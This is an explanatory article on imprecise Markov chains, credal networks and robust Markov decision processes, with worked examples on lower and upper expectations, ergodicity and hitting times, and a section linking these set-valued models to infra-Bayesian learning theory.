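# Imprecise Markov chains, credal networks and decision processes with set-valued transitions, and their relation to infra-Bayesian hypotheses

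## Sets of probabilities in place of single numbers

Markov chains, Bayesian networks and Markov decision processes are mathematical models of systems that involve chance. Engineers use them to predict breakdowns, physicians to weigh diagnoses, and computer scientists to plan a robot's moves. All three require an exact number for every probability, but in practice those numbers come from small samples or expert judgement. Since the 1960s, researchers in operations research, statistics and computer science have developed versions that allow for ignorance about the numbers, and most of them replace a single probability distribution with a set of distributions. These models are called imprecise Markov chains, credal networks and robust Markov decision processes. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that dates from 2020, builds its hypotheses from the same kind of set, so parts of it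 resemble earlier work in these fields.

### Credal sets and their bounds

The basic object is the *credal set*, a closed and convex set of probability distributions over the same outcomes. Convex means the set contains every mixture of its members, and closed means it contains its boundary. The philosopher Isaac Levi named it, and the statistician Peter Walley built a general theory of imprecise probability around such sets, as Kosoy and Pathak (2026) recount in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*.

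Take a market stall that earns 100 on a dry day and loses 40 on a wet one. A forecaster puts the chance of rain, $p$, somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5 and will not commit further. The stall's expected takings are $100(1-p)-40p = 100-140p$, which comes to 72 at $p=0.2$ and 30 at $p=0.5$. So the *lower expectation* of the takings is 30 and the *upper expectation* is 72. For a credal set $K$ and a quantity $f$ that depends on the outcome $x$, the definitions are

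$$\underline{E}[f]=\min_{p\in K}\sum_x p(x)f(x),\qquad \overline{E}[f]=\max_{p\in K}\sum_x p(x)f(x).$$

If $f$ equals 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, the same formulas give the event's lower and upper probability. Since $\overline{E}[f]=-\underline{E}[-f]$, a program that computes one bound can also compute the other. With only two outcomes, a credal set is just an interval with two end points, or one if the probability is exact.

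With three possible outcomes, credal sets can take different shapes. Suppose an urn holds 90 marbles, each red, blue or yellow. We know that 18 are red, 27 are blue and 9 are yellow, but we don't know the colours of the other 36. The chance of drawing red is then at least 0.2, of blue at least 0.3 and of yellow at least 0.1, and the remaining 0.4 could be divided among the colours in any way. The distributions over three colours can be drawn as the points of a triangle, and the credal set is a smaller triangle inside it. Its corners, or *vertices*, are the distributions that result if all 36 unknown marbles share one colour. These are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), in the order red, blue, yellow. A ticket that pays 10 on red, pays 4 on blue and loses 5 on yellow has expected values of 6.7, 4.3 and 0.7 at these vertices, so its lower expectation is 0.7 and its upper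 expectation is 6.7.

Checking the corners is enough because expected value is linear in the probabilities. Every point $p$ of the set is a weighted average of the vertices, $p=\sum_i\lambda_i v_i$, with non-negative weights that sum to one, and so

$$E_p[f]=\sum_i \lambda_i\,E_{v_i}[f].$$

An average always lies between the smallest and largest numbers that go into it. The centre of the triangle, for instance, gives the ticket a value of 3.9, the plain average of the three corner values. The convex set also contains fractional mixtures that no real urn of 90 marbles could match, but they do no harm because, by the same reasoning, a set of distributions and its convex hull have the same lower and upper expectations. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) lists this fact among its basic definitions.

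The lower expectation of the ticket is the minimum of $10r+4b-5y$ subject to $r+b+y=1$, $r\ge 0.2$, $b\ge 0.3$ and $y\ge 0.1$. Finding it is a linear program, which means optimising a linear function under linear constraints, and *Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams* (2020) uses the same formulation for credal sets in general. Solvers find the best vertex without listing all of them, which matters because the number of vertices can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes even when there are few constraints. Looking only at vertices is enough here because the expectation is linear in the probabilities, but it can fail for nonlinear quantities such as variance. If the chance of rain $p$ could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, a variable that is 1 on wet days and 0 on dry ones would have variance $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=0.5$ and not at either end of the interval.

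Škulj (2025) notes in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains* that the lower expectations of all quantities together determine the credal set, which consists of exactly those distributions whose expected values satisfy every lower bound. One can therefore work with the set or with the bounds, whichever is easier to compute.

### The three ordinary models

A Markov chain moves among a finite number of states in discrete steps, and the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. The entry $T(x,y)$ of its transition matrix $T$ is the probability of going from $x$ to $y$, so each row sums to one. Applied to a function $f$ of the next state, the matrix gives the expected value of $f$ from each current state, $[Tf](x)=\sum_y T(x,y)f(y)$. In an imprecise Markov chain, a credal set replaces each row and the *upper transition operator* $\overline{T}$ replaces the matrix, where $[\overline{T}f](x)$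 is the largest value of $[Tf](x)$ that the set for $x$ allows. Krak, T'Joens and De Bock (2019), in *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, also assume that the rows vary separately, so that any permitted row for one state can go with any permitted row for another. A modeller must still decide whether the unknown matrix stays fixed, may change at each step, or may depend on the whole past, and these assumptions can lead to different answers. Sangalli, Quaeghebeur and Krak (2026), in *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains*, define the chain using a single unknown matrix that stays fixed.

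A Bayesian network describes many variables at once. A graph of arrows without cycles records which variables bear directly on which, and each variable carries a table with its distribution for every combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying the matching entries gives the probability of any complete configuration:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

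A Bayesian network over ten yes-or-no variables with at most two parents each needs no more than 40 numbers, while an unrestricted joint distribution over them needs 1,023. A credal network keeps the graph and replaces each row of each conditional probability table with a credal set. The joint distribution then becomes a set as well, and its extent depends on which of several reasonable definitions of independence for sets of probabilities is used.

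A Markov decision process adds someone who acts. In state $s$ the decision-maker picks an action $a$; the next state $s'$ follows with probability $P(s,a,s')$ and brings a reward $r(s,a,s')$. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, measures success by the discounted return, the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may consult the whole history and it may randomise, although in an ordinary process with finitely many states and actions some policy that fixes one action per state does as well as any other. The best achievable value $V(s)$ from each state satisfies the Bellman recursion,

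$$V(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr],$$

which breaks a problem over an endless future into one-step problems.

Grand-Clément's first example has a starting state, a good state and a bad state. One action leads from the start to the good state with probability $p$ and to the bad state with probability $1-p$; the other action swaps these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. With $p=0.7$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the first action is better, and the recursion becomes three equations: $V(\text{start})=0.9\,[0.7\,V(\text{good})+0.3\,V(\text{bad})]$, $V(\text{good})=1+0.9\,V(\text{start})$ and $V(\text{bad})=0.9\,V(\text{start})$. The solution is about 3.32 for the start, 3.98 for the good state and 2.98 for the bad state. On larger problems, a computer starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces it with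 the result of substituting it into the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$.

In a robust Markov decision process, each pair of state and action has a set of possible distributions over the next state, and the decision-maker looks for the policy with the best worst case. In the example, $p$ might lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7. The usual reason for using sets is that estimates from a finite sample carry error. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes exact knowledge of the probabilities as a prohibitive assumption in practice. Since a Markov chain is a decision process with one action, results about robust processes often have a counterpart for imprecise chains.

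### Ignorance with and without weights

Doubt about a probability can also be represented by weights on the possible values instead of a set. In *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, Silver (1963) considered processes governed by one of several known matrices, when it is not known which one. Silver put a probability on each matrix and revised these weights by Bayes' rule as transitions were observed. Averaging over the weights then gives a single probability. If the stallholder thinks the chance of rain is either 0.2 or 0.5, with both equally likely, the effective chance is 0.35 and the expected takings are 51.

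The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that some uncertainty, now called *Knightian uncertainty*, cannot be given such weights. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference as two ways of combining hypotheses. A classical mixture takes their weighted average, while a Knightian mixture takes their union without weights, and its worst member determines the value. For a stallholder with no grounds for weighing 0.2 against 0.5, the guaranteed figure is 30.

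Daniel Ellsberg's urn problem of 1961 is the best-known case for distinguishing the two. This urn also holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both preferences for someone who maximises expected winnings, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. A credal set that gives red probability 1/3 and blue any probability from 0 to 2/3 fits both if bets are ranked by lower expectation. For a prize of 1, the lower expectations are 1/3 for red against 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" against 1/3 for "red or yellow".

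This pattern is weaker evidence about people than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites experiments in which it was rarer than its reputation suggests. It also cites a rival explanation from Al-Najjar and Weinstein, that people may suspect whoever offers the bet can manipulate the odds. The formal point does not depend on how people behave. For a single bet, equal weights on blue and yellow would make the 60 marbles of unknown split equivalent to 30 of each, while the credal set keeps a known even split distinct from an unknown one. Using a set does not force anyone to be cautious, either. *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (Satia and Lave, 1973) works out policies for the best case as well as the worst.

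### What a small learner can state about a large world

An agent that has to learn how its environment behaves usually depends on *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is among its hypotheses. An environment here is a complete rule that gives the distribution of the next observation after every history and action. A learner much smaller than the world cannot include such a rule for the world among its hypotheses. Alexander Appel and Vanessa Kosoy point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) that an exact model of the physical world would have an astronomically large state space and that the world's computational complexity far exceeds the agent's. When the true environment is missing, the learner's forecasts can keep failing. In Brittany Gelb's essay *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a learner assumes a coin has a fixed unknown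 bias and then sees 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on. Its forecasts never settle, and at the end of each run it gives a probability near 2/3 to the side that just came up, although the next run is twice as long and contains only the other side. But a small learner can still state constraints that the world obeys, and Kosoy and Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 with this in mind. Appel, writing as Diffractor, gives the example "every other bit is a 0" in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. This constraint leaves the remaining bits open, and the distributions that satisfy it form a closed convex set. This is why infra-Bayesian hypotheses are sets. The version for an agent that acts, the *crisp causal law*, assigns such a set to each policy.

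A comment on Gelb's essay questions whether the size of the world matters much. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of its largest fully connected group or the size of its largest group with no connections between its points. Both are infeasible to compute for large networks, but one query is enough to tell which function it is, because on a fully connected network of $n$ points the first returns $n$ and the second returns 1. A reply accepts the example but calls such cases contrived, and argues that no class of hypotheses that people could specify and a machine could learn would contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right for agents in the physical world, though no theorem supports it.

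Using sets of probabilities weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it. In Kosoy and Pathak's setting, the learner's list of hypotheses must still contain a true one, but that hypothesis can be partial, with an adversary choosing whatever it leaves open. A hypothesis that permits every distribution is always true but guarantees nothing, so a useful hypothesis needs constraints tight enough to secure a decent worst case. Appel and Kosoy imagine a household robot that uses ordinary probabilities to describe its own movements and the objects it handles, and sets only for the people around it.

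### Chronology

- 1963: Silver's decision processes with uncertain transition probabilities, in Bayesian form
- 1973: Satia and Lave's worst-case and best-case policies
- 1991: Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*
- 1998: Darald Hartfiel's *Markov Set-Chains*
- 2000: Fabio Cozman's credal networks
- 2005: robust dynamic programming, by Garud Iyengar and, separately, by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui
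- 2009: Gert de Cooman, Filip Hermans and Erik Quaeghebeur on the long-run behaviour of imprecise Markov chains
- 2019: Krak and colleagues on the time an imprecise chain takes to reach a given state
- 2020: infra-Bayesianism, by Kosoy and Appel
- 2025: Appel and Kosoy's bounds for agents that learn set-valued models
- 2026: Sangalli and colleagues on reaching times and reaching probabilities (March), Aryal and colleagues' infra-Bayesian learning program (May), Kosoy and Pathak's polynomial-time learner (October) and Grand-Clément's lecture notes on robust decision processes (November)

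## An imprecise Markov chain with two states

A delivery van spends each night in one of two garages, $a$ or $b$. After a night in $a$, the chance $p$ that it spends the next night in $b$ lies between 0.6 and 0.9. After a night in $b$, the chance $q$ that it stays in $b$ lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The manager knows nothing more than this. The van is in $a$ tonight, and the manager wants to know how likely the van is to be in $b$ two nights from now, or in a year. This is an imprecise Markov chain with two states. Each row of its transition matrix has a credal set with two vertices, and any permitted $p$ can go with any permitted $q$.

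### The upper and lower transition operators

Let $f$ give each garage a number, such as the fee for a night there. The upper transition operator turns $f$ into the highest expected fee for tomorrow night, given tonight's garage:

$$[\overline{T}f](a)=\max_{0.6\le p\le 0.9}\bigl[(1-p)f(a)+p\,f(b)\bigr],\qquad [\overline{T}f](b)=\max_{0.1\le q\le 0.4}\bigl[(1-q)f(a)+q\,f(b)\bigr].$$

The *lower transition operator* $\underline{T}$ takes minima instead, and $\underline{T}f=-\overline{T}(-f)$. Let $I_b$ be the function that equals 1 in $b$ and 0 in $a$. The operators map $I_b$ to the upper and lower probabilities of being in $b$ tomorrow. These are $\overline{T}I_b=(0.9,\,0.4)$ and $\underline{T}I_b=(0.6,\,0.1)$, with the value for $a$ written first.

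Hermans and de Cooman (2012), in *Characterisation of ergodic upper transition operators*, define an upper transition operator by three properties, which hold for all functions $f$ and $g$ and every number $\lambda\ge 0$:

$$\min f\le\overline{T}f\le\max f,\qquad \overline{T}(f+g)\le\overline{T}f+\overline{T}g,\qquad \overline{T}(\lambda f)=\lambda\overline{T}f.$$

Conversely, any operator with these properties comes from a family of credal sets, one for each state. An ordinary transition matrix satisfies the middle condition with equality, but the van's operator does not. For the van, $\overline{T}I_a=(0.4,\,0.9)$ and $\overline{T}I_b=(0.9,\,0.4)$, which add up to 1.3 for each starting garage, although the van is certain to be in one garage or the other. The sum exceeds 1 because the two maxima use different values of $p$ and $q$.

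The definition implies that raising $f$ never lowers $\overline{T}f$, and that adding a constant to $f$ adds the same constant to $\overline{T}f$. If two functions differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere, their images under $\overline{T}$ do too, so a rounding error at one step of a long calculation does not grow in later steps.

### Two nights ahead

To find the bounds for two nights from now, start at the end and work back. If the van is in $a$ tomorrow, its chance of being in $b$ on the following night is at most 0.9. If it is in $b$ tomorrow, the chance is at most 0.4. These two numbers are the values of being in each garage tomorrow, and a second application of $\overline{T}$ averages them in the most favourable way. Garage $a$ is now the better place to be, so the maximum from $a$ uses the smallest permitted $p$:

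$$[\overline{T}^2I_b](a)=0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.4=0.60.$$

For the lower bound, the values are 0.6 and 0.1. The minimum is at the largest $p$, which gives $0.1\times0.6+0.9\times0.1=0.15$. Repeating the calculation gives the bounds for later nights.

| Nights ahead | Chance of $b$, starting in $a$ | Chance of $b$, starting in $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 to 0.900 | 0.100 to 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.150 to 0.600 | 0.400 to 0.850 |
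| 3 | 0.300 to 0.825 | 0.175 to 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.188 to 0.750 | 0.250 to 0.813 |
| 5 | 0.225 to 0.806 | 0.194 to 0.775 |
| Limit | 0.200 to 0.800 | 0.200 to 0.800 |

In general, if $X_n$ is the state after $n$ steps, then $\overline{E}[f(X_n)\mid X_0=x]=[\overline{T}^nf](x)$. This is a special case of a theorem about functions of the whole path, which de Cooman, Hermans and Quaeghebeur proved in *Imprecise Markov chains and their limit behaviour* (2009).

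The recursion takes far less computation than searching through sequences of matrices. Four matrices have both rows at a vertex, so there are $4^{20}$ sequences of them over twenty nights, about a trillion. The recursion needs only 40 small maximisations, two per night. The later choices can be made first because tonight's value is a weighted average of tomorrow's values, with nonnegative weights. Whichever weights tonight's choice produces, tonight's value is therefore largest when each of tomorrow's values is as large as possible. In general, the number of maximisations grows linearly with the number of steps, while the number of sequences grows exponentially.

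### Three readings of the same intervals

The intervals for $p$ and $q$ can be read in three ways, which differ in how the true probabilities may change over time. Under the *fixed* reading, the same unknown matrix applies every night. Under the *time-varying* reading, each night may have its own matrix. Under the *history-dependent* reading, the probabilities for the next night may depend on everywhere the van has been, as they would if a dispatcher consulted its log. Each reading allows every process that the previous one allows. Names for these readings vary between authors, and those in the table come from Škulj and from T'Joens and De Bock's *Average Behaviour in Discrete-Time Imprecise Markov Chains* (2021).

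| Reading | Other names | Chance of $b$ after two nights, from $a$ | Chance of $b$ in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | sensitivity analysis, repetition independence | 0.18 to 0.49 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Time-varying | strong or complete independence | 0.15 to 0.60 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| History-dependent | epistemic irrelevance | 0.15 to 0.60 | 0.2 to 0.8 |

With a fixed matrix, the van can reach $b$ on the second night by staying in $a$ and then moving, or by moving to $b$ and then staying there. The total chance is

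$$(1-p)\,p+p\,q=p\,(1-p+q).$$

With a single fixed matrix, the chance after two nights ranges from 0.18, at $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$, to 0.49, at $p=0.7$ and $q=0.4$. The expression is quadratic in $p$, and its maximum occurs strictly inside the interval for $p$, so a search of only the vertices would find a maximum of 0.48. After $n$ nights the chance is a polynomial of degree up to $n$ in the unknown entries, and the recursion no longer applies. The time-varying bound of 0.60 requires $p=0.6$ on the first night and $p=0.9$ on the second, but a single matrix has only one value of $p$.

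The long-run gap has the same cause. For a fixed matrix, the chance of $b$ settles at $p/(1+p-q)$, which ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. If the matrix may change, it can alternate between one with $p=0.6$, $q=0.1$ and one with $p=0.9$, $q=0.4$. If the van's chance of being in $b$ is 0.8, the first matrix takes it to 0.2 and the second takes it back to 0.8. The bounds converge even though the chance in this process never settles. That chance averages 0.5 over time, and as T'Joens and De Bock show, the bounds on long-run averages do not depend on the reading.

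The right reading depends on why the numbers are uncertain. If the van's routine never changes but nobody has measured it well, the fixed reading is right and the interval from 0.2 to 0.8 is three times as wide as it needs to be. If drivers and road works change from week to week, the fixed reading gives bounds that are too narrow. Bounds are also much easier to compute under the wider readings, so an analyst may accept loose bounds for that reason alone.

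For some systems the three readings give the same bounds. De Cooman and colleagues consider a system of $n$ components that fails once $k$ of them have failed. The state of the chain is the number of failures so far, and each step adds one component. With 20 components, each of which works with a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, and $k = 3$, the chance that the system fails lies between about 0.08 and 0.32 under all three readings. Another failure never makes the system less likely to fail, so the least reliable component is the worst case at every step, and one fixed matrix attains the bound. The readings give different bounds for the van because the better garage to be in alternates from night to night.

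### Where memory matters

The time-varying and history-dependent readings give the same bounds for a function $f$ of one future state. Suppose a dispatcher wants the van in $b$ on a certain night. On the night before, the highest permitted probability of this depends only on where the van is. These probabilities give each garage a value, and one night earlier the dispatcher faces the same problem with those values in place of $f$. Knowing the van's earlier locations therefore never helps. De Cooman and colleagues prove that a single sequence of matrices attains the upper bound from every starting state.

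The log can help when the target involves several nights. Suppose the van starts in $a$ and the target is the event that it is in the same garage on nights 1 and 3. A dispatcher who remembers night 1 can choose later matrices to favour that garage, and can achieve a probability of 0.85. A dispatcher who has to choose each night's matrix in advance must use the same $q$ for the last move out of $b$ whether the van spent night 1 in $a$ or in $b$, and can achieve only 0.82. The backward recursion gives the history-dependent figure of 0.85 when applied to functions of the whole path.

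Even for one future state, the agreement depends on the rows varying separately. Škulj (2010), in *Imprecise Markov chains*, gives an example of a set of matrices without this property, in which a single unknown number determines both rows. The van would have such a set if its chance of changing garages could vary from night to night but had to be the same in $a$ as in $b$ on any given night. Its highest chance of being in $b$ after two nights would then be 0.48. The recursion would still return 0.60, because it would use a chance of 0.9 for leaving $a$ and 0.6 for leaving $b$ on the same night. This bound is valid but loose. In robust decision processes, the same condition on the rows is called rectangularity.

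### From sets of matrices to operators

De Cooman and colleagues trace the mathematical study of these chains to Hartfiel and Seneta in the early 1980s. Hartfiel and Seneta's *On the theory of Markov set-chains* appeared in 1994, four years before Hartfiel's book. A Markov set-chain takes a set of starting distributions and a set of matrices, and multiplies every distribution by every sequence of $n$ matrices. This is the time-varying reading, with the set of possible distributions as the object of study. For the van, that set is always an interval. With more states, according to Škulj's 2010 lecture, the number of vertices can grow quickly from one step to the next, and the set need not be convex if the rows do not vary separately.

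In 2002 Kozine and Utkin, who seem not to have known Hartfiel's work, assigned an interval to each transition probability, used linear programming, and studied the long-run behaviour by experiment. Škulj then developed a formal theory of interval chains that carried the bounds forward in time, but keeping only the intervals loses information. Suppose a system starts in either state 1 or state 2, nobody knows which, and moves to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) from state 1 and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) from state 2. After one step, states 2 and 3 are equally likely whatever the starting state, so a bet that wins 1 in state 2 and loses 1 in state 3 has an expected value of exactly 0. The intervals alone put the probabilities of states 2 and 3 each between 0.3 and 0.4, which would allow any expected value from −0.1 to 0.1. Such errors can accumulate over many steps.

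The 2009 operator treatment avoids them by carrying the function backwards instead of the set forwards. Each step optimises over the original credal sets, which are simple to describe, so there is no need to describe the complicated set of distributions that $n$ steps produce. However, each function of interest needs a separate calculation.

### When the start stops mattering

The last row of the van's table is the same for both starting garages. Hermans and de Cooman call an upper transition operator *ergodic* if, for every $f$, repeated application of $\overline{T}$ converges to a constant function, so that the limiting bounds do not depend on the starting state. They found an exact condition for this. Draw an arrow from one state to another whenever the upper probability of that move is positive. The operator is ergodic if and only if:

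- exactly one group of mutually reachable states has no arrows leading out of it;
- after enough steps, every member of this group can be reached from every other in any number of steps, which rules out a fixed cycle;
- from every state outside the group, the lower probability of being inside it is positive after some number of steps.

The van meets the condition because every move has a positive upper probability. An ordinary chain that meets the first requirement always meets the last, but an imprecise one may not. For example, a machine might stay broken once it breaks, and its daily chance of breaking could be anything from 0 to 1. The broken state is the only one that the machine cannot leave. Yet for every $n$, the upper probability that the machine works after $n$ days is 1 if it works now and 0 if it is broken now. For a chain with $m$ states, checking the whole condition takes at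 most $2m-1$ applications of the operator and does not require a list of vertices.

Another test measures how fast the starting state loses its influence. The *coefficient of ergodicity* of $\overline{T}$ is the largest difference between two entries of $\overline{T}h$, over all functions $h$ with values between 0 and 1. For the van it is 0.5, so the gap between the bounds from $a$ and from $b$ at least halves every night, and after ten nights it is below 0.001. *Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains* contrasts this with Hartfiel's older coefficient, which takes the worst case over individual matrices. For the van that gives 0.8, from the matrix with $p=0.9$ and $q=0.1$. The starting state can therefore influence an individual process for longer than it influences the bounds. If Hartfiel's coefficient is below 1, this influence dies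 out in every permitted process, whereas ergodicity of the operator ensures only that it dies out in the bounds.

Long-run bounds that don't depend on the initial state can also be vacuous. One of de Cooman and colleagues' examples amounts to a van that changes garages with a probability anywhere from 0.9 to 1. This interval is a third as wide as the original one, but the long-run bounds on the probability of being in $b$ are 0 and 1. The transition matrices can be chosen to keep the van close to strict alternation and, over a long enough time, to shift it into either phase.

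### Convergence to different limits

For some chains, $\overline{T}^nf$ converges to a limit that depends on the initial state. De Bock, Erreygers and Persiau (2025), in *A convenient characterisation of convergent upper transition operators*, asked when $\overline{T}^nf$ converges for every $f$, whether or not the limit is constant. The sequence always approaches a finite cycle. For example, a van certain to change garages every night gives a cycle of length two. Convergence for every $f$ means that all these cycles have length one.

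Their example has five states. A process that enters $a$ or $b$ stays there. State $c$ leads to $a$, $b$, $d$ and $e$ with probability 1/4 each. From $d$ or $e$ the next state may be $c$, $d$ or $e$, and the model gives no probabilities for these moves. The operator converges, but it is not ergodic, because a process that starts in $a$ never reaches $b$. The upper probability of ending in $a$ is 1/2 from each of $c$, $d$ and $e$. The lower probability is 1/4 from $c$ and 0 from $d$ and $e$, since a process can move between $d$ and $e$ forever.

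The test works in layers. The first layer identifies the groups of states with no way out, here $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$, and checks that neither has a fixed cycle. It then sets aside every state from which the lower probability of reaching those groups is positive, here $c$. The remaining states, $d$ and $e$, can avoid the permanent states indefinitely. The next layer repeats the test on these states, keeping only the distributions that stay among them. De Bock and colleagues prove that the operator converges if no layer contains a group with a fixed cycle. This condition is also necessary if each credal set has finitely many vertices, or if the first layer leaves no states remaining.

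### Running the chain backwards

An ordinary two-state chain whose matrix has positive entries looks the same in both directions of time once its distribution has settled, but the van's chain does not if its matrix may change. Suppose the van is in $b$ tonight with probability 0.8, which the long-run bounds allow, and the next move has $p=0.9$ and $q=0.4$. The probability that it is in $b$ tomorrow is then $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.4=0.50$. Given that it is in $b$ tomorrow, the chance that it was in $b$ tonight is $0.32/0.50=0.64$, whereas the chance of staying in $b$ going forwards never exceeds 0.4.

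Adding such backward probabilities to the model does not repair it. The backward matrix in this example gives a 0.96 chance of going from $a$ to $b$. If $b$ has probability 0.2, applying the matrix raises that to 0.896, which is outside the long-run interval. In his 2025 paper, Škulj found the same failure in another two-state chain and concluded that a set of distributions with a set of transition matrices is the wrong description for a reversed process. He replaces it with a set of joint tables for two successive states. For the van's move above, the table gives 0.02 to $a$ then $a$, 0.18 to $a$ then $b$, 0.48 to $b$ then $a$, and 0.32 to $b$ then $b$. Reversing time swaps 0.18 and 0.48. A settled chain described this way is reversible exactly when its set contains the swapped version of every table in it.

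One linear program gives the bounds for any function of two successive states. The program grows rapidly for longer sequences of states, and Škulj leaves faster algorithms to later work. The results cover the time-varying reading, but the history-dependent reading remains open.

### Continuous time

Some systems can change at any moment, so their models use rates instead of one-step probabilities. Suppose a machine switches between two modes, in either direction, at a rate between 1 and 2 per hour. The chance of a switch within a short time $\Delta$ is roughly the rate times $\Delta$. An *upper rate operator* $\overline{Q}$ optimises over the permitted rates, and for small $\Delta$ the operator $I+\Delta\overline{Q}$, where $I$ leaves a function unchanged, is an upper transition operator. Krak, De Bock and Siebes (2016), in *Imprecise Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, prove for the corresponding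 lower operators that chaining together ever shorter steps leads to a unique limit. With two modes, the mode that is better to be in at the end is also better at every earlier moment, because a switch within a very short time is unlikely. Constant rates therefore attain each bound on a single future state, all three readings agree, and the long-run chance of either mode lies between 1/3 and 2/3. With more modes, the ranking can change along the way. The bounds then follow a nonlinear differential equation with no general solution formula, and Erreygers and De Bock (2017), in *Imprecise Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, give numerical methods with guaranteed error bounds. Erreygers (2025), in *Uniformly continuous semigroups of sublinear transition operators*, covers countably many states, provided that the rate operator is bounded.

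## Hitting times and long-run averages

The bounds so far mostly concern which garage the van is in on a single night. The manager may also want to know how long the van takes to reach garage $b$, whether it is certain to get there, and what share of its nights it spends there, all of which depend on the van's whole path.

### The expected time to reach a target

The *hitting time* of a set of states $A$ is the number of steps a process takes to enter $A$ for the first time, and it is infinite if the process never does. Under a single matrix $T$, the expected hitting time $h(x)$ is 0 for states in $A$. From any other state, one step passes and the process then has to wait from wherever it lands, so

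$$h(x)=1+\sum_y T(x,y)\,h(y).$$

For the van's journey from $a$ to $b$ this becomes $h(a)=1+(1-p)h(a)$, which gives $h(a)=1/p$.

To get an equation for the upper expected hitting time, Krak and colleagues first cap the wait. Let $\overline{h}_n(x)$ be the largest expected hitting time from $x$ if every wait longer than $n$ steps counts as $n+1$. Then $\overline{h}_0$ is 1 outside $A$, and for every state outside $A$

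$$\overline{h}_{n+1}(x)=1+[\overline{T}\,\overline{h}_n](x).$$

Raising the cap never shortens the wait, so these values increase towards a limit $\overline{h}$, which may be infinite. The operator $\overline{T}$ is continuous along increasing sequences, so the limit satisfies

$$\overline{h}(x)=1+[\overline{T}\,\overline{h}](x)\ \text{ for } x\notin A,\qquad \overline{h}(x)=0\ \text{ for } x\in A.$$

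The equation is nonlinear because the row that attains the maximum depends on $\overline{h}$. If the equation has several solutions, the upper expected hitting time is the smallest nonnegative one. Replacing $\overline{T}$ with $\underline{T}$ gives the lower expected hitting time.

For the van, the capped upper values from $a$ are 1, 1.4, 1.56 and 1.624, and they approach $1/0.6\approx1.67$ nights. The lower values are 1, 1.1 and 1.11, and they approach $1/0.9\approx1.11$. The upper bound uses the smallest $p$ at every step and the lower bound uses the largest.

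### Why the three readings agree

A fixed matrix attains each of the van's bounds, so changing the matrix from night to night, or using the log to choose it, cannot widen them. Krak and colleagues prove that this holds for every finite chain with closed, convex credal sets and rows that vary separately. Earlier work mainly covered birth-death chains, in which the state moves up or down by at most one at each step.

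The lower bound has a short proof. In each state, some permitted row attains the minimum in the equation for $\underline{h}$. Because the rows vary separately, these rows together form a permitted matrix $T$, and $\underline{h}$ solves the ordinary linear equation for $T$. The hitting times of $T$ are the smallest nonnegative solution of that equation, so they are at most $\underline{h}$. They are also at least $\underline{h}$, because $\underline{h}$ is already a lower bound for every process allowed under the history-dependent reading. Using $T$ at every step therefore attains the bound. The time-varying reading lies between the other two, so it gives the same lower bound. For the upper bound, the same argument shows only that the hitting times of the maximising matrix are at most $\overline{h}$. The proof needs them to be at least $\overline{h}$, and showing this takes a longer argument.

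The van's location two nights ahead depended on the reading because the best $p$ differed between the two nights. A hitting time has no deadline, so whenever the process returns to a state, the remaining wait is the same problem as before and the same row is best again. An analyst who believes in a single unknown matrix can therefore use the backward recursion for hitting times without loosening the bounds.

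Krak and colleagues also show that a fourth kind of model, the game-theoretic probability of Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, gives the same hitting times. In that theory, the upper expectation of a payoff is roughly the least starting capital with which a gambler, using only the bets that the credal sets allow, can be sure of ending with at least the payoff.

### Nature as the decision maker

The equation for $\overline{h}$ looks like a Bellman recursion with a maximum over rows instead of actions. An imagined player, conventionally called *nature*, picks the row at each step and receives a reward of 1 for every step the process spends outside the target. The upper expected hitting time is the largest expected total reward nature can achieve, and the lower expected hitting time is the smallest.

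| Imprecise Markov chain | Decision process with nature as the player |
|---|---|
| Vertex of a state's credal set | Action in that state |
| One fixed matrix | Policy with one rule for each state |
| History-dependent process | Policy that consults the whole past |
| Upper or lower expectation | Best value that nature can achieve |

The correspondence also covers the earlier bounds on a single future state, where $\overline{T}^nf$ is the best value nature can achieve in an $n$-step process with a final reward of $f$. Krak and colleagues point out that the purpose is different. People usually solve a decision process to learn which actions to take, whereas the analyst of an imprecise chain wants the value and does not need nature's policy.

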